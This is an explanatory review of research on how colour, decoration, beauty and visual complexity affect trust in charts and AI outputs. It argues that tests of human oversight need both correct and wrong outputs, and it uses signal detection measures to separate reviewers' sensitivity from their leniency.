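# Visual polish, source labels and human trust in AI outputs, and how tests of human oversight should control for presentation

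## What does it mean for presentation to raise trust independently of accuracy?

When people check an AI system's output, they see its claims together with a layout, a length, a tone and often a name. Suppose a hospital manager asks such a system for last quarter's readmission rate, and it gives 8% when the hospital's own records show 11%. The manager might see the 8% in a plain paragraph or on a large tile in a polished dashboard with the hospital's colours. The figure is equally wrong in both, so if the manager is more willing to believe it on the dashboard, presentation has raised trust independently of accuracy.

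Presentation here means everything about an output that can change while its claims stay the same, including layout, colour, formatting, tone and the name attached. Visual polish is the part of presentation that makes an output look professionally made. A fair test of whether a feature is presentation is whether a designer could remove it without changing any claim. The hospital's colours pass this test, but a margin of error or a footnote about missing records does not, because each tells the manager something more about the number. Many real redesigns change both the look and the claims, so comparing the old version with the new can't show which change affected people's trust.

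### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on an output or a system, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is acting on the output, as when the manager copies the 8% into a board paper. The two often go together, but a manager with ten minutes before the meeting may well rely on a dashboard she hardly trusts. Raees and Papangelis (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people received advice from AI. They argue that trust ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate, meaning that people followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

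In one medical experiment, trust ratings fell only slightly as an AI system's reliability dropped to zero. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. Over four blocks, the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to zero. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, and only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline without prompting. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, yet participants' final answers still matched the AI's in about 42% of cases. The researchers had also mismatched sound and picture in that block, so some of those errors may have come from confusion.

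Trust in a chart can also mean several things. *Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) separates trust in the underlying data from trust in the display, and trust based on reasoning from trust based on feeling. A hospital manager may trust how a dashboard displays the data and still doubt the records department that supplied it. A single question such as "how much do you trust this visualization?" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of trust, so each participant has to decide what the word means.

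Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only cases where a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. This isolates the AI's influence, since someone who already agreed with the advice may not have relied on it. But it requires people to commit to an answer beforehand, and the hospital manager had no figure in mind before the system supplied one. The wider definition is therefore better suited to studying how people check finished work.

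Measuring over-reliance also requires defining what counts as accepting an output. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), research on reliance has mostly dealt with systems that predict a single label, which a person can either accept or reject. But a dashboard may show a dozen figures, and a reviewer can accept only eleven of them. A study of such outputs needs a verdict on each claim, or at least a stated rule for when the whole output counts as accepted.

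Undetected errors matter most where someone has the job of catching them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor how the system works and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of the resulting harms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

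European law requires something close to this. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to detect anomalies and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically (European Commission, *Article 14*). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main compliance deadline for one large group of these systems, listed in an annex to the Act, is now 2 December 2027. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong number because it appears in an attractive tile, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

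### The four-cell comparison

Measuring this requires four kinds of output: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. For each presentation style, the gap between how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones shows whether they can tell the two apart. Comparing the gap for plain outputs with the gap for polished ones shows how polish affected their judgement.

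Most research on trust in charts covers only part of this grid. In *Do You Trust What You See?*, Pandey, McKinley and colleagues (2023) had 500 people rate real charts from news media, government, science and infographics on qualities such as clarity and credibility. Black-and-white charts scored lower than colourful ones on clarity, reliability and confidence. The researchers studied perceived trust and left aside the "objective" trustworthiness of the data. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means we can't tell from the experiment whether the higher ratings were mistaken or sensible. If every chart in a study is accurate, people who trust the polished ones more have moved closer to the truth. To show that polish harms judgement, a researcher has to include outputs that people ought to reject.

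### Sensitivity and leniency

Signal detection theory provides the calculations for such a comparison. Psychologists use it to study perception, such as whether an observer noticed a faint stimulus. It separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, which in turn depends on a person's sensitivity to errors and their tendency to report one given the evidence they perceive.

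In that account the thing to detect is an error. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turn the labels round and count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity comes out the same either way, while the sign of the bias flips. With acceptance as the "yes" response, let H be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Then:

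d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, which is a position on the bell curve measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Sensitivity is written d' (pronounced "d-prime"). The criterion, c, measures leniency. A lower c means a more lenient reviewer, and a c of zero means the reviewer doesn't lean towards accepting or rejecting.

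The formulas follow from a simple model of how sound each output seems to the reviewer. Impressions of correct and incorrect outputs form two overlapping bell curves, with correct outputs seeming sounder on average. The reviewer accepts any output that seems sound enough to pass a threshold. If d' is the distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, then z(H) equals d'/2 − c and z(F) equals −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c. For convenience, the model assumes that both curves have the same spread, which real data may violate. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes this assumption for simple models of this kind.

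Here is an invented example, in which reviewers judge the same set of outputs in two presentations.

| Presentation | Correct outputs accepted (H) | Wrong outputs accepted (F) | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Polished | 88% | 55% | 1.05 | −0.65 |

The reviewers are almost as good as before at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones (their sensitivity), but they are much more lenient and now accept 55 of every 100 errors, up from 40.

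The effect of polish on reviewers' accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the reviewers see 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. They reach the right verdict on 780 with the plain version (720 correct outputs accepted, 60 errors rejected) and on 837 with the polished version. Polish raises overall accuracy, but it also leads reviewers to accept 15 more errors, and catching errors is the reason for having an overseer. If only half the outputs are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 70% with the plain version to 66.5% with the polished one. Berger and colleagues make the general point with a mathematical model: accepting more of the AI's advice improves joint accuracy where the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it where the person is more accurate. Leniency is therefore not always a fault, but it becomes one when a missed error does much more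 harm than a needless check, as it usually does in the high-risk settings where the law requires oversight.

A study that used only correct outputs would record the rise in H from 80% to 88% but could not measure F, so it could not show whether polish raised, lowered or did not change sensitivity. If F had stayed at 40%, d' would have risen to about 1.43, and the polished version would be better for checking. An F of 53% would leave sensitivity unchanged, and an F of 70% would cut d' to about 0.65.

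The value of c also can't show why reviewers accept more outputs. It falls by the same amount whether reviewers demand less evidence or polish adds the same small boost to their impression of every output, right or wrong. Acceptance rates are identical in the two cases. "Leniency" therefore describes reviewers' behavior without identifying which change caused it.

People don't necessarily start out lenient towards AI answers, either. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicates that reviewers were poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones and leaned towards their own first answer.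 The averages cover only cases of disagreement, where stubbornness is most likely to show, and reviewers who hadn't already given an answer could behave quite differently.

### Leniency, lost sensitivity and gained sensitivity

Presentation can change checkers' leniency, lower their sensitivity, or raise their sensitivity because a clear layout makes errors easier to see.

An interface can make people more lenient, or readier to say yes, without significantly changing the usual performance measures. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations set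 a lower criterion than those who worked alone, by 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but still shifted their criterion. The experiment does not strictly test presentation, because a recommendation is itself a claim and the criterion concerned the theme rather than the AI's output.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) test presentation more closely in *HoT*. They took 120 AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them correct, in which coloured highlights linked facts in the answer to facts in the question. They then made a copy of each answer with the same words but no highlights. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, in one version only, with two minutes for each. Highlights raised acceptance of correct answers from about 79% to 84%, and of wrong answers from about 28%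 to 45%. Students also decided faster with highlights, taking 47 seconds on average instead of 62.

Those group averages give a d' of 1.39 without highlights and 1.14 with them, while c falls from −0.11 to −0.45. The students became more lenient, and may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that they became worse is shaky because the sample was small, students varied widely, and a d' calculated from group averages is only a rough guide to individuals. The increase in accepted errors is harder to dismiss. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI models are right more often than wrong in practice, so highlights could still improve accuracy overall. On their figures, that happens once the AI is right more than about three-quarters of the time, which is the same trade-off as in the invented example.

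Layout can also help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students AI-written solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats: ordinary text, text in highlighted steps, something like program code, or a graph with arrows between the quantities. Students with the graph identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those with ordinary text. All the formats except ordinary text also repeated the key numbers in a summary beside the problem, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

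Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90% on judging whether solutions were correct, higher than the graph group's average of 85.6%. That score therefore doesn't show whether students spotted the errors or were just suspicious of the solutions. Suspicion alone is much less help in naming the exact step that was wrong, so the students' results on that task are better evidence that the graph made the errors easier to see.

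A change in presentation can make reviewers both better at spotting errors and more lenient. In the invented example, suppose a clearer layout raises d' for the plain version from 1.10 to 1.50, while its professional look lowers c from −0.29 to −0.60. Reviewers would then accept about 91% of correct outputs and 44% of wrong ones, so they would let more errors through than before despite judging better.

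## Do colour, decoration and beauty make charts more believable?

Charts are convenient for studying the effects of presentation because a designer can change how a chart looks without changing its numbers. Researchers have varied colours, fonts and bars, added pictures and extra panels, and asked people how much they believe the result. Colour seems to increase belief a little, and a hand-drawn look reduces it quite a lot. The best-known finding, that even a trivial graph makes a claim more persuasive, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiment. Very few of these studies included charts that people should have doubted.

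### Colour

Pandey and colleagues found that people rated black-and-white charts lower on reliability and confidence but not on credibility, which hints that colour matters. They used 410 published charts from an existing research collection, which came with labels for features such as the number of colours, and each participant rated 30 of them on five-point scales. For credibility, people said whether they believed the chart showed real data. For reliability and confidence, they said whether they would rely on its facts and feel confident using it to make a decision. People therefore seem to have been less willing to use black-and-white charts, without doubting that the data were real.

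When the researchers sorted the charts by number of colours (one, two to six, or seven or more), they found differences in clarity but no significant differences in credibility, reliability or confidence.

These results are correlations, because Pandey and colleagues used existing charts, and a chart without colour usually differs from a colourful one in other ways too. Many journals used to charge authors for colour printing, so a black-and-white chart may well come from a scientific paper, with a technical subject and dense labels. Scientific charts scored lower than every other category on clarity, credibility, reliability and confidence. The researchers tested each feature separately, so black-and-white charts may have scored lower partly because many were scientific. Government charts also scored poorly, especially on clarity. News charts scored highest on credibility, reliability and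 confidence, but the reason is also unclear. Pandey and colleagues suggest that news designers make their charts more engaging, but the subjects may also have been simpler, or people may have recognised the outlet. In a small follow-up, 15 people ranked charts by how much they trusted them and explained why. Twelve named the source as their main reason, and only five mentioned how the charts looked.

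In the second of two experiments in *Visualizing Trust* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), 160 people in the United States ranked six versions of a bar chart from least to most credible. They did this for each of four topics, including carbon dioxide emissions and Olympic medals. Some pairs of versions differed in only one feature, such as colour. On average, the coloured version of a chart ranked about one place higher than an otherwise identical grey version, whether the bars were plain or drawn like a cartoon. The researchers had predicted the opposite, partly because earlier work linked vivid colours to emotional reactions. Participants in the first experiment had also tended to see grey as more scientific.

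This is better evidence than a correlation, but a ranking shows only the order of the charts. The coloured chart would move up one place whether it seemed far more credible than the grey one or only slightly more. People also saw all six versions together, which draws attention to differences that someone looking at a single dashboard might not notice. And the statistical test that Song and colleagues used assumes that the rankings are independent, although each participant ranked both charts in a pair and did so four times. The p-values (below 0.0001) are therefore less informative than the size of the shifts.

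### Decoration

An embellishment is a chart element, such as a picture or a decorative font, that carries no data. In their first experiment, Song and colleagues collected eight embellished bar charts and drew a plain version of each, keeping the data and the layout. Four of the originals were cartoon-style, with hand-drawn bars and lettering like those of the data journalist Mona Chalabi. The other four were image-style, with pictures of real objects instead of ordinary bars. Each of the 148 participants saw one of the two styles as well as plain charts, and rated how credible each chart's message was on a seven-point scale.

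Plain charts averaged 5.04 and embellished ones 4.34. Nearly all of that gap came from the cartoon-style charts, which averaged 3.76, while image-style charts averaged 4.88. When people had to choose the more credible of two charts, they were about 15 times more likely to pick a plain chart than a cartoon-style one, though the interval is wide, from roughly 6 to 40. They showed no significant preference between plain and image-style charts. Their choices followed the same pattern when the researchers asked which chart they would use in a professional presentation.

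A forced choice can make a mild preference look strong. Song and colleagues gave about a quarter of the participants a third option, "neither", and this weakened the preference for plain charts without removing it. Some people evidently found the two versions equally credible and had been picking one because they had to.

Participants gave reasons both for and against decoration. Several liked plain charts because nothing distracted from the facts. Others took decoration as a sign of effort, and one said of an image-style chart, "Someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing". Both versions of each chart showed the same numbers, so neither group was responding to a difference in the data.

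The second experiment tested the elements of the cartoon style separately. Changing an ordinary font to a hand-drawn one, while keeping the bars and colours the same, lowered a chart by about 2.75 places out of six on average. Changing plain bars to cartoon-style ones lowered it by about one place. The hand-drawn font lowered charts by more than colour raised them. When the researchers asked people which features reduced credibility, 71% chose hand-drawn fonts and 44% chose cartoon-style bars.

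Song and colleagues describe their result for image-style bars inconsistently. In the abstract they list these bars among the features that enhanced credibility, in a label in their first figure they say the bars lowered it, and in the discussion they call plain and image-style bars similarly credible. Neither of their experiments supports the abstract's claim. In the first, image-style charts scored only slightly below the plain average. In the second, which compared the two directly, people ranked plain bars significantly higher, both overall and on all but one of the topics. Together, these results suggest a small loss of credibility that may depend on the subject.

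Song and colleagues argue that plain charts have a style too, and that people have learned from decades of software defaults to associate it with science and detachment. Not everyone shares this association, since 22 of the 160 participants ranked plain charts as the least credible. The experiments also show why it's worth separating decoration from visual polish. Chalabi's charts are the work of a skilled professional, but a chart in her style looks informal, and people marked it down.

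The researchers looked for signs that some people or topics were less affected, and mostly found none. Charts on touchy topics, such as politics, got much the same ratings as charts on neutral ones. Scores on a short test of chart-reading skill didn't predict how credible people found the charts either, but that result concerns ratings in general and doesn't show whether skilled readers are better at ignoring decoration.

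### Beauty

People usually react to a chart as a whole rather than to its colour or lettering alone. The psychologists Chujun Lin and Mark Thornton studied that overall reaction in *Fooled by beautiful data*. According to Notes on Persuasion's summary, *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, three of the studies used 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news publications and 439 from social media. Participants said how beautiful each graph looked and how much they trusted it. In all three collections, they placed more trust in the graphs they found more beautiful, and the effects were large.

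Hue, brightness and saturation were the strongest predictors of how beautiful a graph seemed. Graphs with vibrant colours were rated highest, and those combining black, white and red lowest. This fits the experimental result for colour in Song and colleagues' rankings, although here the link between colour and trust is indirect, through judgements of beauty.

These three studies have the same weakness as the survey of published charts. Clarity may make a graph seem both beautiful and trustworthy, even if beauty itself has no effect on trust. People may also find a graph better looking because they already agree with it. The same caution applies to Lin and Thornton's evidence from outside the laboratory. More beautiful graphs on Reddit received more comments, and more beautiful scientific graphs came from papers with more citations. But a well-funded laboratory might produce both attractive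 figures and influential papers, even if nobody cites a paper because of its looks. Lin and Thornton found no such link for news graphs, though Notes on Persuasion points out that they had to estimate the reports' impact from social media activity.

Lin and Thornton then ran an experiment that varied both how beautiful graphs were and whether they were misleading. People trusted the same data more when it appeared in a more beautiful graph, but making a graph misleading did not reliably lower their trust. Of these chart studies, this experiment comes closest to testing whether presentation raises trust independently of accuracy.

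People were already poor at telling fair graphs from misleading ones, so the extra trust they gave beautiful graphs looks like leniency towards fair and misleading graphs alike. The most beautiful misleading graph would then be the worst case, because its beauty increases trust while its being misleading reduces trust little or not at all.

This result may not apply to charts with wrong numbers, because a graph can mislead without containing any. A bar chart whose axis starts at 90 instead of zero can exaggerate a difference even when every number on it is correct, whereas the hospital manager's 8% is false however anyone draws it. The study may also have found no effect because the misleading features were hard to spot, and a more blatant distortion could well have lowered trust. Finally, the participants were giving their impressions of graphs and were not responsible for finding faults.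 Someone who had that job and could check the hospital's records might do better.

Lin and Thornton also asked why beauty had this effect. People inferred that whoever made the more beautiful graph was more competent, and once the researchers accounted for that inference, beauty had no significant effect of its own on trust. This suggests that beauty increased trust by making the graph's maker seem more competent.

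People can like a chart and still distrust it. *From content to context*, a qualitative study of COVID-19 charts in British newspapers, found that likability and trustworthiness often differed. Participants liked a chart in *The Daily Telegraph* about how well people were following government advice, but gave it low scores for trust because it rested on a survey they found unclear, from a source they didn't know. They trusted a chart in *The Economist* about flattening the curve of infections, but didn't like it. Likability is not quite the same as beauty, and a qualitative case study can't show how common such cases are. Still, these participants considered where the data came from, which is a better basis for trust than looks, and gave it more weight than the chart's appeal.

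### Adding a chart to a text

Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that the mere presence of a chart persuades people. In one experiment, people read a short text about a medication, and some also saw a simple graph that made the same claim. About two-thirds of those who read only the text believed that the medication worked. Among those who also saw the graph, the share was 97%, according to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*. Tal and Wansink concluded that elements people associate with science can make a message more convincing without changing its content, and they reported a similar effect for a chemical formula. The finding understandably drew press coverage, since it is simple, a little alarming and a clear example of presentation raising trust.

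Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered a less alarming explanation. Two bars of different heights are harder to misread than two numbers in a sentence, which people can easily skim, so the graph may have helped people see how effective the drug was. If so, they believed in the drug because they understood the evidence for it, not because the graph impressed them.

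Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the experiment four times, on two online platforms, with a total of 623 participants. They did not find the original effect. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and in some of the experiments it was less persuasive. The charts seemed to improve understanding, but only very slightly. Taking the four experiments together, they conclude that the chart contributed more to understanding than to persuasion. They leave open the possibility that the original effect exists under particular conditions.

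Brian Wansink, who co-wrote the original study and was known mainly for research on eating, resigned from Cornell University in 2018 after a faculty committee found academic breaches. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, quotes an account by David Randall that lists misreported data and problematic statistical techniques among the breaches. This doesn't show that the graph experiment was faulty, but it is a reason to give the replications more weight, and they don't support citing the 97% as an established effect of graphs.

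The proposed explanation, that charts persuade by looking scientific, is still useful even though there turned out to be little effect to explain. If a chart raises belief, researchers need to know whether it did so by looking scientific or by making the evidence clearer. They can't tell from a chart about a drug that works well, because both would raise belief, but they could tell from one about a drug that barely works. If the chart persuades by looking scientific, it should raise belief in the drug even when its two bars are almost level. If it makes the evidence clearer, the nearly level bars should make people more doubtful. Tests of oversight need wrong outputs for the same reason, though here the claim is weak rather than false.

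Adding a chart may still raise trust in other settings. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which news articles seemed more credible with static charts than without them, and other work in which interactive charts made readers more engaged but not significantly more trusting. But a chart in an ordinary news article often adds figures that the text leaves out, and it is reasonable for readers to trust an article more because it shows more of its evidence.

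### Visual complexity

A dashboard with several panels, labels and colours can look impressive or crowded, so its complexity might raise or lower trust. Elhamdadi and colleagues found that people trusted charts more when they considered them clear and easy to understand. Participants liked line charts better than bar charts, and trusted line charts less as they grew more complex. People also tended to see the data behind simpler charts as less biased. That would be an odd inference to draw from layout alone, since a simple chart can leave out important information.

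A larger experiment held the data constant and had a different result. Kylie Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort*, tested 24 bar and area charts, built up from a minimal black-and-white design by adding colours, notes and extra panels such as a world map. Half of the charts were labelled as data about COVID-19 and half as data about penguins, with the same underlying values. Each of 759 participants saw one chart, rated its complexity from 0 to 100, answered questions about its content from memory, and then rated two kinds of trust.

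To measure trust in the data, the researchers asked people whether they trusted the data and whether they were sceptical of the information. Complexity had no significant relationship with their answers. Of the two measures, this one is more relevant to the worry that an elaborate design lends false authority. The researchers had expected little change because the data stayed the same. But keeping the data the same isolates any effect of presentation, and the sample was large enough that a sizeable effect would probably have shown up, so the result is evidence against a strong effect of complexity on belief.

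Kylie Lin and colleagues describe four stages in how trust in a chart's visual design changes with complexity. Trust falls slightly as very simple charts become a little more complex, rises through the middle range, falls again as charts become overwhelming, and then rises for the most complex charts. They suggest that moderate complexity encourages people to engage with a chart, while the most complex charts may seem authoritative to people who have given up trying to understand them. The second explanation is worrying for oversight, because people would then trust a display more once they could no longer check it.

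However, the evidence for the curve is weak. It explains about 2% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 1.3% for a downward-sloping straight line. The researchers chose it after comparing ten curves of increasing flexibility. Its first and last stages each cover less than five points of the 100-point scale, at the ends of the range, where flexible curves are least reliable. The term "trust in the visual design" also overstates what they measured, since the two questions asked whether the chart was easy to understand and whether it was difficult to use. A person could find a chart easy to understand and use without believing it.

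A more reliable finding is that people did slightly worse on the comprehension questions when the charts were more complex, but their trust in the data didn't fall. The complex charts were also the colourful ones, so colour may have raised trust while clutter lowered it, leaving no visible change overall. An experiment that varied colour and clutter separately could find effects that this one could not detect.

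Visual complexity often comes from additional information, which makes it harder to separate their effects on trust. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes an experiment on COVID-19 forecasts in which trust rose as the display included more forecasts, then levelled off and even declined as it became visually complex. The early rise could be sensible, because a reader who sees several models agree has good reason to be more confident. Only the later fall looks like a reaction to the display itself.

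### Which features raise credibility, and for which charts?

The table sets out the main findings by feature. The last column records whether the researchers deliberately varied how sound the charts were.

| Feature | Effect on trust or credibility | Main evidence | Soundness varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour instead of grey or black and white | Raises it, by about one place in six | Song and colleagues; correlations in Pandey and colleagues | No |
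| Hand-drawn font | Lowers it, by about 2.75 places in six | Song and colleagues | No |
| Cartoon-style bars | Lowers it, by about one place in six | Song and colleagues | No |
| Image-style bars | Lowers it slightly, on most topics | Song and colleagues | No |
| Overall beauty | Raises it | Lin and Thornton | Yes, in one experiment |
| A simple chart beside a text | No reliable effect on persuasion | Dragicevic and Jansen | No |
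| Greater visual complexity | No clear effect on trust in the data | Kylie Lin and colleagues | No |

The features that raise credibility are mostly those of an ordinary, competent chart from an office or newsroom: colour, a standard font and plain bars. AI software can produce all of them by default, as easily for a wrong figure as for a right one. A hand-drawn font has the strongest effect in the table, and it lowers credibility. An organisation could in principle use such a font for unchecked figures to stop staff from trusting them too readily. Song and colleagues gave people no unsound charts to catch, so it is unknown whether this would make staff check more carefully or just trust every figure less.

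Only Lin and Thornton's experiment deliberately varied whether the graphs were sound. It included misleading graphs and asked people to rate their trust. None of these studies recorded how often people accepted sound and unsound charts under each design, so nobody can calculate sensitivity or leniency from them.

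## Why does appearance affect belief, and when is it a fair guide?

Psychologists have several explanations for why a better-looking chart or report might be more believable, and not all of them imply poor reasoning. Processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, may make a claim feel true. The halo effect is the tendency to treat one good quality, such as beauty, as evidence of others. Shallow processing means judging by the surface for lack of the time or knowledge to judge the substance. People may also infer from a careful design that its maker probably took care over the numbers. All four could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions about which features matter and when the effect should disappear.

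### Ease of reading

If fluency affects belief, anything that makes a claim easier to read should make it more believable, even if the claim looks no more attractive. The classic experiment, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out, such as blue and red, and others in colours harder to see, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the easier-to-see statements true more often than chance, and the harder-to-see ones true at chance level. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

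The effect of contrast on belief may also be less robust than researchers had thought. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, reached this conclusion after combining the results of their two online studies with published studies. Their participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them truer.

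The evidence that repetition affects belief is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that a familiar sentence is easier to process. A rival theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. If that theory is right, the finding is little evidence about the effects of fonts and colours.

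In *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations*, Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong tested the idea by making scatterplots harder to read. Their six changes, which they call camouflage, were blurring the points, making them half transparent, outlining them, adding gridlines, changing the scale and making points overlap. In the first experiment, 612 participants estimated what percentage of the points fell within a given range. They were slightly less accurate with camouflaged charts. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), although it is described as significant in a figure caption. Participants also did not report that the camouflaged charts took significantly more effort.

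In the second experiment, 624 people imagined that they had event tickets to sell and divided them between two companies with different pricing strategies. One company presented its strategy in a clear chart and the other in a camouflaged one. On average, people gave 51.8% of their tickets to the company with the clear chart and rated its trustworthiness at 3.89 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.68 for the other company. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and ease of reading may not have caused them. The first experiment was meant to check that camouflage made the charts harder to read, but its results did not clearly show this. One form of camouflage also altered the data, because the researchers shifted the points' coordinates by 20 units on a 100-unit axis to make them overlap.

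A related line of research claimed that hard-to-read fonts make people think harder. In its best-known experiment, which had only 40 participants, people did better on trick maths problems when the font was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with an easy font and 1.42 with a hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Klein, Vianello and colleagues' *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project, did not replicate a similar finding about logic puzzles. According to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, the original effect was 0.64 standard deviations and the replication's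 was −0.03.

Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) report a partial exception in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*. They studied how much people's choices depend on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Font had no reliable effect in tests with four scenarios, but in a large sample a hard-to-read font made people less susceptible to the wording. This is weak evidence that an awkward font would make staff check figures more carefully.

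### Halo, haste and inferred effort

If a halo effect is at work, people will rate an attractive report higher on accuracy, usefulness and anything else they're asked about, even if an ugly version is just as easy to read. They would give much the same ratings if they inferred that more effort went into the attractive report, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Lin and Thornton found that people thought the makers of beautiful graphs were more competent, which fits both.

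One way to separate inferred effort from a halo effect would be to tell readers that the software applies the same template to everything it produces. Readers who took the polish as a sign of effort would then have no reason to be impressed by it. A halo effect should persist, because it doesn't depend on any belief about how the report came to look that way.

Asking people why they trust a chart won't establish how its appearance affects them. In *Trustworthy by Design*, McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025) had 40 people rank charts by trustworthiness and explain their rankings. From the results, they advise designers to invest in aesthetics and convey professionalism. They deliberately studied considered judgements rather than subconscious trust. Someone influenced by the halo effect of an attractive chart may not know it, and would probably give a more respectable reason for trusting the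 chart.

If shallow processing explains why appearance affects belief, appearance should matter most to people who are hurried or ill-informed, and less once they have the means to check. Some evidence supports this. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) describe a "truthiness" effect in which people making rapid judgements are readier to believe a claim beside a related photo, even though the photo is no evidence for it. But knowledge doesn't reliably protect people. In the research that Ye and colleagues review, repetition increases belief even among people who know the relevant facts or have a financial incentive to be accurate. In the ticket experiment, scores on a graph literacy test did not predict how much people trusted the companies.

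In an oversight test, the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers are rushing, giving them more time should help. If they take polish as a sign of effort, telling them how the system formats its answers should help, but it would do little about a halo effect.

### When polish is a fair guide

Being swayed by appearance isn't necessarily irrational. *Reversing the Truth Effect* describes three experiments testing whether people rely on fluency, or ease of processing, because they have learned that it tends to go with truth. In one, participants were trained on statements where the easy-to-process ones were usually false, and afterwards they judged such statements less true. In another, the reversal learned with colour contrast carried over to repetition. So people seem to learn what fluency indicates about truth, and to be able to relearn it.

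Ease of reading is often a good cue to accuracy, since a report may be easy to follow because its author understood the subject. People go wrong when the ease comes from something unrelated, such as a larger font, and they don't notice.

A similar argument applies to effort. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, a costly act tells others something about a person if it costs capable people less than it costs the rest. Polish used to take time, and careful people were presumably readier to spend it. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all producers are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones polish their work but only 20% of the careless ones do. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a polished item is careful work:

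P(careful | polished) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80

A reader who knew nothing else would be right to trust the polished item more. Now suppose AI tools make polish almost free, so that 95% of careful producers and 90% of careless ones have it:

P(careful | polished) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

That is barely better than a coin toss, even though producers are as careful as before. The chance has dropped because the ratio between the two rates has fallen from 4 to about 1.06. A reader who still goes by the old rates will overestimate the chance of careful work by almost 30 percentage points. A lack of polish is still a mild warning, since only a third of unpolished items are now careful work, but just 7.5% of items are unpolished.

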